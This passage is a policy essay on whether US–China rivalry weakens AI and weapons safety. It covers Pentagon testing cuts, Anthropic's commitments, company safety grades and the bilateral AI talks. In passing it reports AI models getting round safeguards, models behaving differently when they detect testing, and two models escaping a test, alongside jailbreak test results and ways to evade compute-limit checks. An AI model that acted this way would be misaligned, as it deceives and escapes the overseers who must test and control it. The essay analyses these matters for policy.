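Hegseth also wanted every AI contract to permit "any lawful use". In February Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and that the dispute went to court. His stated objection, that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, concerned authority rather than China.

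The administration has since become more cautious. On 6 June it issued a memorandum that again called for faster adoption but also required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems used for national security. Klare attributes the change partly to AI models that had got round their safeguards. Rivalry with China had not eased, so rivalry alone cannot determine how careful the American government is.

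### The office that tests American weapons

In 1983, Congress set up an independent office, DOT&E, to oversee weapons testing, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests. The army, navy and air force do most of the testing, while DOT&E checks whether the tests are adequate and reports the results to Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. The order's effects are unusually well documented because Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine them. The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) and the Department of War's budget request, *RDT&E Programs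 (R-1)* (2026).

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025, of which 106 were filled | 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026 |
| Weapons programmes overseen | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Budget | $336 million for 2026 | $112 million requested for 2027 |

The Pentagon's total budget for research, development and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion, while the testing office's share would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents per thousand dollars. Congress may refuse to cut the office's funding. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Democratic lawmakers complain of a budget cut of almost 80 per cent, but for 2026 Congress gave the office nearly as much as the office had spent in 2025.

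The remaining officers told GAO that the loss of staff left them overseeing more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped a support contract. Military Times reports that the office has a gap in its expertise on electronic warfare and no longer has a directorate for emerging technologies. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, and its staff feared that the armed services would use that track to avoid tests required by law. By the end of July it had also removed its annual public reports from its website, which will make future problems harder for outsiders to spot.

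None of this proves that American weapons have become less safe. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but no case in which a faulty weapon reached troops. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or been cancelled.

The reasons for the cuts are also mixed. Hegseth said that they would remove redundant work, save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was arguing that buying weapons that might not work is better than going to war without them, which is at least partly an argument from rivalry. But *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, had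 helped to trigger the decision. The administration also cut staff across the government, and might well have cut this office even without a rival. The cuts came seven months before the AI order and affected weapons of every kind.

### Chinese and Russian testing

Neither China nor Russia publishes comparable figures. Chinese military experts have complained about weak testing standards, Xi called for more rigorous tests in July 2026, and some procurement notices allow suppliers only three to six months. CSIS observes that Russia has been willing to try half-finished weapons in combat. None of this shows how many testers either country employs, how much it spends on testing, or whether those numbers change when the United States does something alarming.

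The American cuts are known largely because American auditors counted them, so they do not show that the Pentagon is the most careless of the three militaries. The PLA might have ten times as many independent testers as the Pentagon or a tenth as many. A defender of Hegseth's order can say that the United States must hurry because China does not stop to test, and a critic can say that China tests thoroughly and will have the better weapons, but neither has the data to support the claim about China.

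Russia's haste comes from the war in Ukraine. If a drone that costs a few hundred dollars misses its target, its makers learn something and send another. Such trial and error is reasonable for developing cheap drones but would be very dangerous for developing software that warns of a nuclear attack.

### Anthropic's promise and its delay

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

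This applies premise 5, that rivals would not match restraint, to companies. It is about as direct as such evidence gets, because Anthropic itself gave competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. It is weaker evidence about safety in practice, because Anthropic had never stopped training under the old promise, and nobody knows whether it would have done so if the promise had required it.

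Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.) He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

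At the time, Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model, so the delay fits the theory that a leader has room to be careful. The delay also required little sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Other motives are also possible. Less than two weeks earlier, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of what it did in February.

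Competition with China was much the same in February and November, so it does not explain why the company loosened its commitments in one month and slowed its training in the other.

### American and Chinese companies compared

American companies publish more about safety than Chinese ones, on average, but the average hides large differences among the Americans. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies' practices, gave these grades in December 2025:

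| Grade | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| C | Google DeepMind | |
| D | Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Zhipu |
| D− | | Alibaba |

The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, and Chinese companies must also pass security assessments that the government does not publish. A company may therefore get a low grade because it discloses little, even if it does more safety work than the index records. But tests of the models themselves also found a difference. In September 2025 CAISI tested models using a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, which anyone can download to repeat the test, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

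AI companies are producing more safety documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary. Testing has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use. A company could therefore know less about its model than it did two years ago, even if it spends longer on tests.

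None of these assessments shows that racing causes low standards. Chinese companies may do less safety work because they have less money and compute to spare. They may also, as Martin Chorzempa thinks, be waiting to borrow American solutions to alignment. Waiting would mean underinvesting in safety, but probably not because of a race.

### Rivalry between companies

Meta, xAI and Anthropic are all American and face the same Chinese competitors, yet their safety grades differ as much as those of Anthropic and DeepSeek. National rivalry cannot explain the differences among the three American companies. It could still lower standards at all of them, but for most decisions competition from other American companies is a more likely cause. If OpenAI delays a model by two months, the customers it loses will probably go to Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's argument in February was also about other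 developers, whatever their nationality.

Rivalry between states may affect companies mainly through their governments. A common rule would let American companies slow down without losing ground to each other, but a government that fears China may refuse to impose one. Arbel and Tokson think that without race policies companies would still compete, but would take the time to test their systems, if only to avoid lawsuits. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and companies have neglected safety in many industries that were not described as races.

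The Pentagon provides better evidence than companies do of the effects of rivalry between states, because it has no commercial competitor. A Pentagon order gives speed priority over some risks, and a testing office there has fewer than half its former posts. This is enough to take seriously the prediction that rivalry lowers safety. Most of what outsiders can see at companies would probably be much the same if China had no AI industry.

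### Why rivalry might make AI safer

A military that expects to fight has a strong reason to test whether its software can tell a destroyer from a container ship, because a weapon that does not work is no use against a rival, and soldiers who distrust a system will leave it switched off. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, so fear of a powerful rival can evidently accompany more testing as well as less.

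Plumb and Horowitz, who both held senior Pentagon posts under President Biden, call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) describes a command system that engineers built alongside its future users. The system had a first working version in 18 months and was in global use six months later. Both want the United States to win what they call the AI race, and Plumb used to run the office in charge of the system, so neither is a neutral judge of its success. But they are right that some safeguards save time. A flaw found in the first month is much cheaper to fix than one found in the finished weapon, and a December 2025 GAO report recommended that testers join a programme when it is first planned and test it repeatedly as it develops.

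Companies, too, sometimes add precautions while racing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

This argument works best for failures that the user notices. An army will complain if the rifles it bought jam. But if a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, and if a model behaves well for years before doing something disastrous, nobody has a reason to complain until it is too late. Rivalry could therefore make AI more reliable in daily use while leaving the worst dangers neglected.

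### What data would show an effect

To test whether rivalry lowers safety, researchers would need an event that suddenly made a rival look stronger and had no other connection with safety. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is a good candidate because it surprised American companies. If developers recorded how many days they tested each model before release, how many people did the testing and how many known problems remained, researchers could see whether testing shrank after R1 appeared. They would also need to compare those models with products that had no Chinese competitor, since testing might have been getting shorter anyway.

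Researchers could use the same records to distinguish the effects of rivalry between companies from those of rivalry between nations. Suppose American companies normally test a model for 60 days. If they cut this to 45 days after any impressive release, Chinese or American, the cause is ordinary competition. If they cut it only after Chinese releases, rivalry between nations has an effect of its own. Companies keep most of these records private, but the outside auditors promised in the White House Accord could collect them.

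The most useful evidence on armed forces would compare the number of serious faults found after delivery in similar weapons with and without independent oversight. The programmes that the Pentagon dropped from its oversight list are a poor comparison group, because officials chose which ones to drop. Congress could create a better one by having the testing office choose some fast-track programmes for oversight by lottery.

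The cheapest improvement to the online game would be to add another group of about a hundred people who face the same choices and risks but have no opponent. They would win the prize by reaching a fixed distance. If they played Safe more often than people with an opponent, that would be the first experimental evidence from this game that rivalry itself makes people less careful.

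## Agreements between rivals on AI

Premise 5, that rivals would not match restraint, is hard to test because neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to slow down. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the American AI executives' call for slower development in September 2026, but companies cannot negotiate for a country. The closest evidence is a few smaller understandings about AI that the two governments have reached since 2024.

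### From Lima to Washington

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it their firmest agreement on AI. It required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer make that decision. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to consider the recommendation.

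President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, the China specialist Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

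On the morning of his meeting with Xi in Washington in September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). At the White House, Xi then urged AI safeguards (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)), so Trump seems to have been wrong about China's position. Trump resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a simple form of the argument from rivalry.

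The White House nevertheless announced two agreements after the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its fact sheet. In a U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. They would also open a "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

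The fact sheet also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Two days after the summit ended, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The two governments had agreed to talk but disagreed about what the talks might lead to. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Guo wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

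Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October, along with the White House accord. Perhaps Trump saw no contradiction, because an incident channel deals with accidents after they happen, while working together on safety could mean shared rules. But that week would have confused anyone in Beijing trying to judge how serious the American government was.

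### What the incident channel is for

Suppose an American model escapes from a test, as two OpenAI models did in July, and hacks into a Chinese hospital. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American addresses and might reasonably suspect the American government. With a working channel, American officials could tell them within hours that a company had lost control of a model, and explain which files to look for and how to shut the model out.

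An American government that really had attacked the hospital might send the same message, so China would want evidence. Good evidence would include details of how the model got in, which might help China break into American systems.

The governments have not said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, has said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of hacking and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are promising subjects because both governments have good reasons to fear them.

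A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from the American secretary of defense.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, three days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful even between rivals. If American testers have found a way to tell when a model behaves well only because it is being watched, they lose little by explaining it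 to Chinese testers.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". These quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They may not be word for word, because the same article quotes Trump opposing "strong" regulation in a speech where other reports quote the word as "robust".

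The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and he put it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

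These are quite different promises. A drone that chose and attacked a truck without human approval would break the first, but probably not the second, because attacking one truck is unlikely to count as a major action. The third would allow a general to approve an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets for days. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

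The Chinese account is shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's statement, not as an agreement, though it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Xinhua's fuller report in Chinese adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation.

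| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, with a central role for the UN in governing AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, with nothing about military decisions |

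The lack of any mention of military decisions does not mean that Bessent invented the agreement. Summaries of such meetings leave out a great deal, and the PLA's own newspaper insists that commanders must decide. But in a dispute over a Chinese weapon, the American government could not cite a published Chinese promise and say that the weapon violated it. The Lima statement is stronger in this respect, though it covers much less.

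### Russia and the talks in Geneva

Russia took no part in the Lima statement or the AI dialogue, but Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where the three approved a "Declaration toward Peace". In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) lists its contents as UN reform, more fuel, complaints about international courts and the old principle that nobody should fight a nuclear war, with no mention of AI. The three promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

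The main forum that includes Russia is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, came to the November 2026 conference with a proposal to begin negotiating rules. After a week, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

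About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. Campaigners put most of the blame on Russia. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

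The Geneva talks fit poorly with premise 5, that the United States is ready to hold back but its rivals refuse to join in, because the American government was among those refusing. China has said for years that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but in a 2018 position paper it defined them as weapons that, among other things, learn by themselves and cannot be stopped once started. Hardly any real weapon meets that definition. Russia's V2U drone, which probably chooses its own targets, would not meet it unless it also learned from experience in flight.

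Britain wants to involve more countries through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for 2027, when Britain will lead the group. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Independent checks would go further than anything the United States and China have agreed. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, and Burnham has no obvious way to change its position. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain is also waiting for other countries before it restrains its own companies.

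### What an inspector could count

A promise to slow down would be worth much more if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching the limit would take 30,000 of these chips a little over three months, and an inspector would have to detect a secret run of that size.

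1. Count the chips. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so the inspector could begin with their sales records and then compare serial numbers in the data centres. Smuggled chips would be missing from the records, and so would any that China made secretly.
2. Look for data centres. Thirty thousand chips in one place need a large building, cooling equipment and heavy power lines, all of which show up in satellite pictures.
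3. Measure the electricity. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. The meter would show that they were busy, but not what they were doing.
4. Find out what the chips are computing. A company may be training a forbidden model or answering its customers' questions, and the building looks the same from outside.

The fourth step requires access to the rival's data centres. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to limit how much inspectors have to see. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the billions of numbers that make up the model's weights. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether they got the same fingerprints. Both governments would have to trust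 the chips, but Chinese officials might well suspect that an American chip with a reporting function also reported other things.

A developer could evade such a system by spreading the training over a dozen smaller sites, or by dividing it into stages that each stay under the limit. Somebody could also copy the finished weights onto a disk and carry them out of the building. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. If that number fell to a fifth of its previous level every year, a project that takes 30,000 chips today would take 1,200 in two years, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

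For some years, inspectors could probably verify compliance with a limit on large training runs. In Gan's model of a joint pause, they needed only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. The political obstacle looks larger than the technical one, because each government would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings that also serve its armed forces and spies.

### Why weapons are harder to check

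A limit on weapons autonomy would be hard to verify because inspectors would have almost nothing to count. A single software setting may determine whether a drone needs an operator's approval before it attacks, so an army could show inspectors drones that require approval and change the setting later that day.

Even with wrecked Russian drones to examine, Ukraine cannot always tell how they chose their targets. If Russia had left the modems in the later V2Us, it would have been much harder to prove that they operated independently. Satellites could eventually establish how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they cannot show whether a drone is set to choose its own targets.

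Armed forces also have a good reason to keep inspectors away from the software, because anyone who knows how a missile recognises a destroyer could work out roughly how to disguise the ship.

Human involvement is hard to check even when an army cooperates fully. Suppose an officer receives a list of 40 targets from a program and approves all of them in two minutes. The records would correctly show that a human approved every strike, though the officer spent an average of three seconds on each. Nobody has said what "involved" means, so it is unclear whether this would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding.

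### Cover for racing

Governments could be using the talks to look responsible while they race, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. Trump gave his speech against AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Pentagon's order to put speed first is still more detailed than anything the two presidents have agreed.

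Nothing announced so far would delay any AI model or weapon. The important terms are all undefined, so either government can claim to be complying whatever it does. Both leaders also benefit from appearing to agree. Trump can reassure Americans who are worried about AI, and Xi can look like a responsible statesman without accepting any limits.

The people running the talks may matter too. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, responsibility for AI talks has passed from diplomats and science officials to the two countries' trade negotiators, and the talks will probably lean towards export controls. Trade negotiators usually exchange concessions, and if China offered safety measures only in return for chips, American officials would see the safety talks as a way for China to catch up. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators are also suspicious, and think the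 Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

### The case that talks change behaviour

Rivals often compete and negotiate at the same time, so chip restrictions in the week of a summit do not prove that the summit was a sham. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were still building missiles when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned manoeuvres such as mock attacks on each other's ships. It needed no inspectors, because every captain could see what the other ship was doing and neither navy wanted to start a war by accident. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards.

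An AI incident channel could work for the same reason. Neither government gains if an escaped model is mistaken for an act of war, so neither has much reason to cheat. Officials may still be slow to admit an embarrassing accident. Some analysts cited by CBS News thought the September agreements mattered mainly because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

The talks have also expanded over time. In May the two governments agreed only to hold a dialogue, in September they added the channel, and in November they discussed military decisions. Within eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to favouring minimum guardrails. Domestic politics may explain much of that change, but his new position is likely to make negotiation easier for Chinese officials.

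Vague promises can also be useful inside a government. An American officer who thinks a new targeting system gives people too little time to object can now cite the president's understanding with Xi. A Chinese officer can cite Xi's words about human control, much as officials who worry about losing control of AI can cite the essay in *Qiushi*. In this way, the talks might change a weapon even without inspections. There is no public example of this yet, and the officer would still have to persuade superiors who want the system quickly.

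So far the talks have changed what the leaders say about AI but have had no visible effect on what their governments build. Calling the incident channel "cover" goes too far, though, because it would serve both countries' interests even if they raced as fast as they could. The test of the channel will be whether they define what counts as an incident and then report one that makes them look bad.

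Premise 5 is therefore wrong about measures against accidents that require little sacrifice, which China has been willing to match. It is still a guess about a real slowdown. China might refuse one, and its dismissal of the American executives' proposal suggests that it would at least be suspicious. But the American government has never offered China a slowdown, so it cannot cite a Chinese refusal. Chinese officials could defend their own version of premise 5 with similar evidence, including the American position in Geneva and Trump's refusal to work with China on safety.
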